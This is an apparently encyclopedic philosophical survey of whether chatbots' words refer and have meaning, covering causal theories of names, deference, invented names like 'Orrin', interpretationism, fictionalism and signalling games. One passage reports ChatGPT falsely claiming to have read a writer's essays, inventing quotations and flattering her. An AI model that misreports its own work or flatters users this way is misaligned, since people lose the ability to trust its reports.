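Their thesis is about what words refer to, which can differ from what a speaker refers to. If you mistake a stranger for your neighbour Tom and say "Tom looks tired", you are referring to the stranger, but the word "Tom" still refers to your neighbour. So a chatbot's "Peano" could refer to Peano without the chatbot referring to anyone.

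Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a chatbot's "Peano" refers to Peano. A causal connection with earlier uses of a name can be too weak for reference. Suppose a program counts how often each letter follows each other letter in English books, then prints letters at random with those frequencies. One day it prints "Peano". Books about Peano slightly affected the frequencies, but the program hasn't used his name. To refer, a model's tokens must continue the earlier uses in the right way, which for Mandelkern and Linzen depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community. They count chatbots' apparently ordinary conversation as some evidence that they belong. This is weak evidence, since Bender and Koller's imagined octopus also conversed that way for a while.

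Membership in a speech community might require the ability to draw the usual inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen see no obstacle here, because models are best at learning connections between words. Membership might also require an intention to use a name for whatever it refers to in one's community. Luke's case rules out the more demanding intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs. Small children seem to have the modest intention implicitly, though they can't explain what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have it. On their account, words refer as members of a community use them, and a model may or may not be a member.

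### Training in place of an intention

Koch thinks the argument works even if language models have no mental states at all. He separates learning a name from using it later. People use familiar names automatically, without intending each time to follow earlier speakers, so later uses require only that the speaker not intend to depart from the name's reference. But when someone first learns a name, something must ensure that their future uses continue those of earlier speakers. In people, an intention does this, and Koch argues that the design of a language model's training does it for the model, because developers build models to apply words as the training texts do. In his view, Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like the aardvark, and such cases can't arise in a system that can't decide to rename things.

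The design doesn't quite guarantee this. If you tell a chatbot that you have called your aardvark Peano, it may answer that Peano will need plenty of ants. That token of the name refers to your pet, not the mathematician. Koch allows chatbots to pick up names from a conversation, so he can say that the chatbot has joined a second chain, which starts with you. But then something must determine which chain a particular token continues. Fidelity to the training texts won't always determine this, but the rest of the conversation usually will.

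Koch extends the argument beyond names. Kripke thought words such as "gold" work in much the same way, with people introducing the word for whatever substance certain samples are made of. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid just like water has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, their people had the same beliefs about the liquid they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth because the samples were different. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, yet "elm" refers to elms when they say it, partly because they rely on people who can tell the difference.

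Koch draws on the philosophers Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger to argue that the same holds for any word that people introduce with samples and apply to whatever is relevantly similar. He counts "money" and "point guard", a basketball position, among these words. So if names in a model's output keep their reference, "water", "tiger" and "money" should keep theirs.

Koch also considers a rival theory by Gareth Evans, who worried that Kripke's account makes it too hard for names to change their reference by accident. "Madagascar", for example, apparently named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misapplied it to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it. Koch adapts this to language models by counting data about which words occur near a name as information. A name in the model's output then refers to the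 main source of the human writers' information. Koch thinks that under either theory the reference belongs to the word, which inherits it from people's use. He leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything.

### Grammar without a theory of names

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that a chatbot's "Peano" refers to Peano but rejects Koch's argument for this. Koch wrote that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. Green doubts this because people don't seem to learn words by placing them in a mathematical space according to which words appear near them. A person can also say that a beach ball in front of her is red, or use words to apologise, and on Koch's own assumptions a model can't do either. But Koch needs only the reference to stay the same, however the model learned the word, so the objection weakens the argument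 less than it seems to. Green allows that a weaker claim might be enough.

Green's other complaints are harder to answer. Koch considers explicit intentions to follow earlier speakers, and the mere absence of an intention to depart from them, but speakers can also have implicit intentions. If someone mentioned Barack Obama several times and then told us that she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had been talking about him. So the absence of a contrary intention may not be enough. And even if Koch is right about names like "Peano" and words for kinds like "gold", no one introduced "not", "every" or "might" by pointing at a sample, so the theory doesn't explain how a whole sentence has its meaning.

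Green's alternative draws on one of the speech acts distinguished by the philosopher J. L. Austin. In a phatic act, someone utters words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar, even if she doesn't know what they mean. For example, you can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. Other people can then quote you, and the quoted words still mean that the dog barks, so you may have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that settled in the shape of those letters would not form words, because grammar played no part in arranging it. Green argues that language models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, and that their words therefore have their usual meanings, which belong to the public language.

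However, grammar alone doesn't make a program's "Peano" an English word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a language, English*, that has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. A program sensitive to the grammar of one is equally sensitive to the grammar of the other. Green can do without Kripke's theory of names, but to count the program's "Peano" as English, he also has to appeal to the fact that it comes from English texts.

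### Tokens, words and people

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy question whether models have the kind of words that could carry such a history. The software behind GPT-4 split "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", whereas a linguist would divide it into three meaningful parts, "motion", "-less" and "-ness". If the units a model works with don't match words or their meaningful parts, it is unclear how a word's causal history could pass through them.

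Printed text can contain words even if the system builds them from fragments that refer to nothing. A telegraph operator sends "Peano" as dots and dashes, none of which refers to anything, and the person at the other end receives a name. The test is whether the system produces the whole sequence because people used it as a name. A model that joins two fragments into "Peano" can do so because writers repeatedly used that name to talk about him.

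Baggio and Murphy also argue that causal histories work only for a narrow class of words. It is hard to say what thing or event the use of "democracy" or "mathematics" would lead back to. What "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. What "us" refers to depends on whom the speaker means to include. So even if Koch is right about names, a chatbot's "Peano taught here" may refer to Peano without referring to a place.

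Baggio and Murphy's deepest objection applies to people's words too. They follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that words don't refer, but people refer by using them. On this view, Luke's text and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data. The only difference is how she treats them, because she suspects that someone meant something by the text but not by the trail. To refer to Peano, Luke needs intentions and a mental model of the world, and Baggio and Murphy think language models have neither.

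They ask whether a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spelled out English sentences would have any philosophical significance, even if it wrote as fluently as one trained on Wikipedia, and they think it obviously wouldn't. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, since the trails have no history of use for the model to inherit. The example supports Mandelkern and Linzen's view, because the two models could print the same sentences and differ only in where their training data came from.

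Baggio and Murphy want to keep judging whether what chatbots write is true. Peano taught in Turin, but if the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" were false only under some reader's interpretation, there would be no common standard for checking a chatbot's biography of him. Baggio and Murphy suggest that a chatbot's text can be about the same subject as a person's text would be, even though only people refer, not chatbots or their words. In this sense, a chatbot's summary of physics papers is about electrons.

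This concedes less to the sceptic than it seems to. If words never refer, "Peano" fails to refer in an encyclopedia just as it does in a chatbot's output. And for "Peano taught in Bologna" to be false, the text must still be about Peano and not Gödel. Something has to connect the name to one man, and the obvious candidate is the name's history.

### An argument from two premises

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach a more radical conclusion.

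1. A token has a literal meaning on an occasion only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.

It follows that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is a small flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false, although it would be true on her listeners' interpretation. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant. Intentions also seem to settle what "tall" means when she calls a five-year-old quite tall, since he isn't tall for a human being.

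They then generalise to words that aren't ambiguous in this way. The same sounds or letters could belong to any number of possible languages, each with its own conventions. A "boot" can be part of a car in British English but is only footwear in Canadian English, so Sita's intention determines which English she is speaking. They think this intention can be implicit, so people needn't think about conventions whenever they talk. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment, and she intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

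These examples show that someone's intention can determine which meaning a word has, but not that a word has no meaning without such an intention. Suppose a company prints vocabulary cards from a list of common English words, and one card has only "bat" on it. No one at the company had either meaning in mind, but it is more natural to say that the word on the card has two meanings than that it has none. Green takes this view of a chatbot's "Aristotle", which could refer to the philosopher or to the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. Usually the surrounding text makes one reading much more likely, and otherwise the name is ambiguous.

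Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the company at least intended to print English words. But that intention only connects the card with English, and a history of copying from English texts might do the same. To defend the first premise, they therefore need to show that such a history can't substitute for intentions.

They give several reasons for the second premise. The software that cuts text into tokens does so without regard to which units have meaning. The same kind of network can process images or proteins, and nothing in the numbers it receives indicates that they stand for language. It is trained to predict tokens, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together. In their contrasting example, Sita tells someone to take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street because she remembers where the train goes. She could express that belief in various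 ways, whereas a model's next token comes from a random draw, and different draws may lead to incompatible answers.

Their claim that "bat" gets the same vector whether it is about the animal or the sport is wrong about current models. The vectors are the same only at the first stage, before attention adjusts them. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study by Coenen and colleagues, who found that the vectors for an ambiguous word in the language model BERT formed separate clusters for its different senses. This removes one reason for thinking that a model couldn't intend one of the senses, although separating them isn't the same as intending one.

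The claim that a model trained to predict tokens can represent only tokens is also doubtful. The taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues studied learned only from lists of directions, yet it used its activations for particular Manhattan intersections to choose turns. That network isn't a chatbot, and it doesn't intend anything in the ordinary sense. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit intentions simply as connections between internal representations and behaviour. By that definition, researchers would have to look inside a model to find out whether it has any.

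Their point about randomness is better. If a model gives "Turin" a probability of 0.5 and "Bologna" 0.4, a random draw determines which city it names as the place where Peano taught, and it would be odd to call the result an expression of belief. The point is weaker when nearly all the probability goes to one answer. It also doesn't show that "Peano" fails to refer in both versions of the sentence. The second premise may be true, but their evidence doesn't establish it.

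### Can deference replace intentions?

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument suggests that a chatbot's words could get their meaning by deference, as Luke's "elm" gets its meaning from people who know about trees. In the simplest version of this idea, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "weak deference", a word has its conventional meaning if its user acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it that way. They object that Kripke also required the speaker to intend to defer. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to an aardvark has acquired it from people who use it for the emperor, but she doesn't defer to them, because she doesn't intend to.

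They agree that the intention can be implicit. A student who reads about Peano on a website acquires a concept of him, and that concept later leads her to say "Peano". If she also named her pet aardvark Peano, a second concept would have to lead her to say the name when she meant the pet. According to their second premise, a language model has no such concepts, so it can't defer.

Kripke's text supports them, since he does require an intention to keep the reference. But his example shows only that a contrary intention can break a chain. Koch's argument concerns the case where there is no intention either way, which the example doesn't cover. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe a case where Sita's own choice of meaning plays no part. She overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and reports it in the same words, without knowing which kind of bat is meant. The earlier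 speaker's intention then settles what her word "bat" means. She presumably intends to defer to that speaker, but the example shows that the intention that selects a meaning needn't belong to the person who produces the token.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald instead compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. They think a model's outputs have derived meaning in a similar way, partly because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the point about photocopies but deny that it extends to language models. If the people who wrote the training texts had spoken English*, a language with the same sentences as English but different meanings, the model would have learned the same parameters and printed the same words. They conclude that the model is sensitive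 to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

That test would count against the photocopier too. If Carson's words had meant something else, the copier would have produced the same pages, and those copies would have had the other meaning. Similarly, the models in the mirror-planet example were identical, but their "left" stood for opposite sides. A better reason to distinguish models from photocopiers is that a model writes new sentences. Every sentence in a copy of Carson's book expresses something she intended to say, but a chatbot's sentence about Peano may express something no one has ever intended to say.

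Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why chatbots are so useful. They say that readers give the outputs "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, you take "bat" to mean the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and likely to be informative. Any reference therefore belongs to the reader's pretence. It follows that, strictly speaking, the chatbot hasn't printed a false sentence about Peano, which is the consequence Baggio and Murphy wanted to avoid. A reader who complains that it has is objecting to her own interpretation.

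### The designers' intentions

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler denies that a chatbot's names belong to Kripke's chains, but he thinks its designers' intentions can give its sentences meaning and truth even if it has no intentions of its own. He describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account. Their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message is for one of them, although no employee had either man in mind when it went out. The father had meant himself by "Samuel" when he filled in a form at the bank, and the bank had set up its system to address its customers.

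This also helps with an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye use against a theory like Evans's. They imagine a chatbot telling a man called Muhammad his credit score. If the name refers to the main source of the training data about people called Muhammad, it may refer to a famous boxer. But if the chatbot is working from the customer's record, the name can refer to him, just as "Samuel" refers to a customer in the bank's e-mails.

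Wheeler argues that Koch misunderstands training, because a model uses the texts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer. What those philosophers meant makes no difference to the count. He supports this with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which by its own account only summarize public documents. The basic facts about training aren't in dispute, but they don't settle whether learning from such patterns can continue a chain of uses. His comparison also fits the random letter program better than a language model. A word count discards almost everything that people wrote about Peano, while a model learns which words go with his name in particular.

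Wheeler compares a chatbot to a thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F." The thermostat intends nothing, but its makers designed it to display truths, and it does when it works. Similarly, ChatGPT's makers designed it to give true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. An accidental duplicate of ChatGPT, with no designers and no training on human writing, would say nothing true or false. On this view, what ChatGPT's words refer to depends on its designers, who in turn relied on what people had written.

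The designers' general intention to produce true answers doesn't determine who "Peano" refers to, and they may never have thought about him. No customer record connects the name with him either. Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats names rather like descriptions, as Searle once thought people did. That brings back the problem with Luke. If a model's texts contained little about Peano except the claim that he proved incompleteness, the description would fit Gödel, and the chatbot's mistaken sentence would be true. The designers could avoid this by intending the chatbot's names to refer to whatever they refer to in English. But then "Peano" refers to Peano because of the name's history in English, and the designers' intention only connects the machine with that history.

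### Consumers of a name

Grindrod starts with the history of the name and asks what a new user needs to rely on it. He applies the distinction between producers and consumers of a name from Evans's later work, *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Producers know the name's bearer and can recognise him. Peano's colleagues in Turin were producers, because they could greet him by name and add to what people knew about him. Consumers have learned the name from others and depend on the producers for its reference. Since Peano died in 1932, practically everyone who uses his name today is a consumer. Grindrod counts language models as consumers too, which puts a chatbot in the same position as a historian of mathematics who never met Peano.

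A consumer must still take part in the practice of using the name, and Evans was thinking of people. Grindrod's other source, Ruth Millikan's account of linguistic conventions, gives a condition that a machine might meet. For Millikan, a convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. The name "Peano" has spread because it often enough helped writers and readers to think about the same man, and new tokens of the name have that function because people copy them from old ones. Copying, in her sense, requires that the new token would have differed correspondingly if the earlier ones had been different. The copier doesn't have to intend to follow a convention.

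A language model seems to meet this condition. If mathematicians had always written "Piano", the chatbot would print "Piano" when someone asked about the axioms of arithmetic. The random letter program doesn't meet it, because changing the spelling of one man's name would hardly affect what it prints. The condition also covers new sentences. "Peano taught in Bologna" may never have been written before, but its words and grammar have precedents.

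Unlike functional theories of mental content, Grindrod's argument requires only that the words have a function, which comes from the people who kept using them. "Peano" therefore refers to Peano as a word in the public language, and the chatbot's sentence about him can be false even if none of its internal states represents him. This is the simplest of the positive accounts because it doesn't require a substitute for the model's intentions or a designer with the right intentions. It doesn't imply that the model has asserted anything. It also helps less with "here" than with "Peano", because past use establishes only that "here" refers to the speaker's location, which leaves open who is speaking and where.

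## A name that a chatbot makes up

Mathematicians and historians used the name "Peano" long before any chatbot did, so a chatbot's token of the name could inherit its reference from them. But chatbots also make up names, and *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses such names to test the popular view that language models are like libraries. A librarian can tell a visitor something that isn't in any of the books, but a library has no thoughts of its own and only passes on what authors wrote. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which she calls cultural technologies. Lederman and Mahowald add the claim that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the combined view "bibliotechnism". A plainer name for it is "the library view".

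### How a new sentence could inherit its meaning

On the library view, a model's words can have meaning only because the words people wrote have meaning, as with a photocopied book. But copying can't explain the meaning of a whole sentence that nobody has written before.

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a much simpler kind of program, the n-gram model, which chooses each word by checking which words followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. If n is 1,000, hardly any two passages match for that long, so the program just copies. If n is 1, it ignores the context and draws words at random, in proportion to how common they are. Each word is still a copy, so "Shakespeare" still refers to Shakespeare, but the program will almost never produce a sensible sentence. Suppose the five words of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" have these frequencies (the figures are invented):

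1/100,000 × 1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/(5 × 10¹⁸)

The sentence would turn up about once in five quintillion tries. Lederman and Mahowald think that even if it did, its words would have meaning but the sentence wouldn't, because nothing in the program connects the words with each other. If n is 2, the program might print "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". The program still doesn't connect "Shakespeare" directly with "plays", and Lederman and Mahowald regard such output as a borderline case.

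Another simple program does better by taking a sentence that someone has written and replacing each name with one drawn at random from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it. The name comes from one text and the rest from another, and the program reliably preserves the grammar that connects them.

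A sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense, like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail", so Lederman and Mahowald rely on a language model's sensitivity to whether text is intelligible. As a rough test, they ask whether the model would produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and gibberish after training on gibberish. Language models pass, so the library view can explain how most of their new sentences have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this explanation, but it shows that a library can pass on the meaning of a sentence it doesn't already contain.

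### Marion Starlight and two towers

To find a harder case, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, and joined the Committee of Public Safety. Starlight became increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, the revolt of July 1794 against the leaders of the Terror. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that a model succeeds only if nobody in its training data used the name for that person, so no earlier token of "Marion Starlight" can supply the reference.

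A defender of the library view could answer that the new name is an alias for "Robespierre." That name has a long history of use, and the alias might borrow its reference from it, as a spy's code name does. So in a second task, a model has to draw a new picture with keyboard characters, name parts of it, and use those names to describe it. Suppose a chatbot draws two towers, one six lines high and the other four, and adds, "Orrin is the taller tower, and Tull has a flag." (This example is invented, since Lederman and Mahowald describe the task but print no picture.) Nobody can have used "Orrin" for this tower before, because the tower didn't exist. Yet if the chatbot says that Orrin has three windows and the drawing shows two, it has said something false about Orrin.

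In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald wrote that establishing how reliably models can do this would take much more work. In a later, related experiment, reported in *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), researchers gave models that process both images and text invented names for things in pictures. The models used the new names most for unfamiliar objects and least for things that already had an ordinary name. As the researchers altered a picture further, models that had adopted a name tended to keep using it, though less often. The researchers supplied the names, so the experiment doesn't show that models can coin names, but it does suggest that a new name can guide what some models say later.

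### Can people supply the reference?

The library view could survive if human intentions gave "Orrin" its reference in some other way. The intentions might come from the people who rate a model's answers, but Lederman and Mahowald expect models without that training to manage the task about as well. They might instead come from the developers, who could have a general intention that the model's words refer to things, much as a thermometer's makers intend it to show temperatures that no one has thought of. Lederman and Mahowald reply that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and that it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. This second reply is weaker than the first, because Dennett's example of the coin device showed that identical machines could differ in content if people installed them for different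 jobs.

**The person who writes the prompt** may intend the new name to refer to whatever the answer describes, but that intention doesn't seem to determine what the name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that a program producing random prompts happens to produce exactly theirs. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, though no one had intended anything by the prompt. Few people will have firm intuitions about such a strange coincidence, but the towers are a simpler example. A user who asks for a picture with named parts doesn't decide which tower is Orrin. Similarly, if you ask a friend to name your two kittens, you agree to accept her names, but she decides which kitten gets which.

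**The reader** is the most promising source of reference, according to Lederman and Mahowald. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had proposed in 2021 that a machine's words mean whatever would give an interpreter the most knowledge. This explains why words the wind forms in sand by chance mean nothing, since nobody could learn anything from them. But if a species of frog evolved to croak only before rain, with a croak that sounded like the English word "rain", people could use it to predict the weather, yet the frog wouldn't be speaking English. Also, a reader who skims the answer and takes Orrin to be the shorter tower has misread it, so the name's reference can't depend on how each reader takes it.

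She missed the description, "the taller tower". Lederman and Mahowald mention descriptions only as something the user might have in mind, but perhaps a description in the text can fix the reference by itself. This works well for Orrin but less well for Marion Starlight. The increasing paranoia suggests Robespierre, but the fit isn't perfect. Two other members of the Committee of Public Safety, Saint-Just and Couthon, died on the guillotine with him, and the best-known pamphlet of 1789 was by the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived all three.

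Suppose you guess Saint-Just, and the chatbot answers that it was Robespierre. A person who set this puzzle would usually have had someone in mind from the start. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so you could rerun the conversation many times from just before your guess and see whom it names. If it named Robespierre half the time and Saint-Just the other half, nothing before that point would have settled which man the name referred to. If it named Robespierre nearly every time, something in the model or the text would have favoured him. You could run this test without assuming that the chatbot had an intention, though the result would help to show whether it did.

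### Naming without the right intention

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that even people don't need the right intention to name something. They imagine a friend who draws a rooster and a frog and writes, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker." The friend meant to name them the other way round, but Ted is still the rooster and Fred is still the frog, because that is what the friend wrote. On their view, what a new name refers to depends on the circumstances in which someone introduces it and on conventions for interpreting the introduction. "Orrin is the taller tower" would therefore name the taller tower Orrin even if the chatbot intended nothing.

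Stone and Stojnić treat Marion Starlight in the same way. They say that if a friend gave the same description but had misremembered the facts about another revolutionary, Paul Barras, the text would still be about Robespierre. This is less convincing. Barras helped to overthrow Robespierre and lived until 1829, so if you guessed Robespierre and your friend said, "No, Barras", you would probably object that Barras wasn't executed. That objection treats the text as a false description of Barras. So it can matter whom the speaker had in mind in a guessing game, whereas in the drawing the sentence is enough to attach the name.

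Computer code supports their account of the drawing. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that adds up twelve monthly rents and stores the result under a name the chatbot made up, "total_rent". When the program runs, the name stands for that sum, because the programming language has a rule that a name stands for whatever the program last assigned to it. This is true whatever the chatbot intended, and even if no one reads the code. People made the rule, but nobody had to think of this name or this sum for the rule to apply.

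English speakers have long introduced names with sentences like "Orrin is the taller tower", and a model can learn the pattern from them. The library view could therefore allow models to inherit ways of introducing names as well as the names themselves. Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who denies that models have intentions needs a new theory of how names begin. Stone and Stojnić offer one that they also apply to people. On their theory, the chatbot's words have meaning and reference, but it remains open whether the chatbot itself refers to or asserts anything.

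### Interpretationism

Lederman and Mahowald explore a different solution. If a model can intend "Orrin" to refer to the taller tower, the usual account of how people introduce names also applies to it. According to interpretationism, which they associate with Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation of this kind makes accurate predictions, applies to a wide range of situations, and is easy to use.

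An apple doesn't qualify as having desires, because supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will fall. A woman who buys coffee does qualify, because from her desire for coffee we can predict that she won't want more after several cups but may want some tomorrow, and nobody could work this out from the physics of her atoms. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn people's remarks into questions, fooled some users, but we can predict its mistakes better from those rules than from any beliefs we might attribute to it.

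Language models are harder to dismiss in this way. If you tell a chatbot that Lu is a professor of French history, it may go on to say that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. Its parameters fully explain these answers, but no one could use them to predict what it will say next. We can easily predict much of what it says by supposing that it believes Lu is a professor. An invented detail can also fit the pattern, since a chatbot that wrongly says Lu teaches at Harvard will probably put her office in Cambridge. If a chatbot's answers were wildly inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs.

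If the chatbot intends "Orrin" to refer to the taller tower, we can also predict some of its behaviour, such as which tower it will change if you ask for a door on Orrin. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that made-up names should make us more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. They have some sympathy with accepting the library view for ordinary text and denying that the new names refer. In the earlier version, they also allowed that the same behaviour supports the weaker claim that a model has representational states of some more general kind. If Stone and Stojnić are right that naming doesn't require an intention, a successful new name is poor evidence of one, although the model's later behaviour could still be good evidence.

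A chatbot's behaviour doesn't always support taking its words at face value. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays. It hadn't retrieved the essays, but it claimed to have read "every word", praised them extravagantly and quoted lines she hadn't written. If it had believed that it had read them, the false quotations would be surprising. A desire to please her would predict the praise better. An interpretationist can therefore attribute beliefs and desires to a chatbot without supposing that it believes what it writes.

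### The model or the character

It is also unclear whose beliefs these are. You could ask a chatbot to defend Robespierre as his lawyer and then to attack him as his prosecutor. To predict its answers, you would attribute one set of beliefs to the lawyer and another to the prosecutor. You might also attribute to the model the aim of playing whichever part you ask for. Interpretationism allows both kinds of attribution, provided each helps with prediction. The new name gives some reason to attribute beliefs to something beyond the character, because if you asked the chatbot to continue as a pirate, it could still add a door to Orrin, using a name that an earlier character introduced.

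Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbots' outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". He relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe, in which a prop is a real object that determines what people are to imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is to imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. Similarly, if cracks in a rock happened to spell out a story about three bears, people could enjoy the story. For Mallory, a chatbot's text is a prop, and the chatbot is a fictional character who has beliefs and intentions and says things with the text.

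Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can find the town of Crotone by looking at the arch of the foot. Mallory thinks people can learn from chatbots in a similar way without being deluded, for example when Siri tells them that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou. On this view, a character has named a tower in the story, but outside the story neither the model nor the character has named anything. Only the user has real thoughts about the tower. Mallory treats whether the network's internal states represent anything as a separate question.

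Fictionalism has trouble once someone uses the name to get something done. If you tell the chatbot to make Orrin taller, you are giving a real instruction about a particular tower. Mallory could say that you named the tower by taking up the word, so the word got its reference from the exchange. But then the chatbot's earlier remark about three windows was neither true nor false until you took up the word, although anyone could have checked it against the drawing. "Total_rent" is even harder for fictionalism to explain, because the computer that runs the program isn't imagining anything.

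The view is more plausible for companion chatbots. Krueger and Roberts (2024) argue in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* that users pretend such a chatbot has a life of its own, and they consider what users imagine it doing when no one is looking. Friend and Goffin discuss similar proposals in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, along with critics' fears that people who respond to chatbots as real persons may become dependent on them or vulnerable to exploitation.

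### Full attribution, without consciousness

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue the opposite in *Going Whole Hog*, that sophisticated language models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents" with understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. On this view, the model itself named the tower and can be wrong about it. They refuse to infer from facts about computation that a chatbot is "just" a program that predicts words. They also reject arguments that models lack something necessary for thought, such as a body or intrinsic intentionality, replying in each case that models do have it or that thought doesn't require it. They answer objections based on models' errors by pointing out that people make similar errors.

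Stone and Stojnić consider the argument that people make sense of chatbots by attributing many attitudes and abilities to them at once, and that this works so reliably that philosophers should be slow to distrust it. They object that this leaves unexplained what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be. Training on raters' preferences doesn't guarantee that a model will consistently favour texts that convey a particular claim. In the conversation with Guinzburg, for example, someone who attributes full agency to ChatGPT has to say whether it lied about reading her essays or was sincerely mistaken. We would look for a motive or a false memory in a person, but it isn't clear what would distinguish a lie from a mistake in a chatbot.

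*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes this broad view as an unusually wide-ranging defence of mental states in language models that is neutral about consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald explain that interpretationism is neutral too, because it attributes beliefs based on patterns in behaviour, whatever the system is like inside and whether or not it feels anything. They point out that many theories attribute beliefs and desires to spiders and fish, and they doubt that language models are conscious.

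Whether a chatbot has moral status also remains open if moral status depends on being able to feel pleasure or suffer, since a chatbot could intend "Orrin" to refer to a tower without feeling anything. Someone who thinks frustrated desires are bad for whoever has them, even if they are never felt, would have more reason to worry. But they would first need to decide whether the desires we attribute to a chatbot because they help us predict its answers are the kind that matter morally.

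## Signals that machines invent, and reasoning text that models write for themselves

A chatbot that names a tower "Orrin" relies on English conventions for introducing names, and a person reads the result. Machines can also exchange signals that nobody taught them and nobody else reads. If these signals have content, it can't come from a human reader or from a community of speakers. Philosophers model such cases with a simple two-player game that David Lewis described in 1969.

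### One lantern or two

During the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church agreed to watch the British army and hang one lantern in the steeple if it came by land, or two if it came by sea. Paul Revere, who could see the steeple but not the army, would then warn the countryside. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville use this as an example of Lewis's game in *Signals that make a Difference*. It has two states (land and sea), two signals and two acts (the two possible warnings), and both players succeed if the warning matches the route. The opposite code would have worked equally well. Lewis called a code that always leads to the right act a signalling system, so this game has two of them.

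Revere and the sexton settled their code in advance. Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2008), explains how players could arrive at one without any agreement. The sexton has an urn for each route, containing a ball marked "one lantern" and a ball marked "two lanterns". Revere has an urn for each signal, containing a ball marked "land" and a ball marked "sea". A coin toss decides the route. The sexton draws a ball from the urn for that route and shows that number of lanterns, and Revere draws from the urn for that signal to choose his warning. Both players then put their balls back. If the warning was right, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn he drew from. If it was wrong, they leave the urns as they were.

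At first the lanterns carry no information. Suppose the British then come by land, the sexton draws "one lantern" and Revere draws "land". The probability that the sexton shows one lantern is now 2/3 for a land attack but still 1/2 for a sea attack, so seeing one lantern raises the probability of a land attack from 1/2 to 4/7. Each success makes the same combination more likely to recur. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that if the two states are equally likely, this process leads with probability 1 to one of the two signalling systems, and chance decides which. The players don't need to understand the game, so they could be very simple programs.

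Signalling is less certain to succeed when one state is much more common than the others. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao note in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (2017) that, in models of evolving populations, senders then often end up using the same signal in every state, and receivers ignore it. If the British came by sea nine times in ten, Revere could always warn of a sea attack and be right 90 per cent of the time without looking at the steeple.

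### Measuring the information

Skyrms measures what a signal tells us about a state by how much it changes the state's probability:

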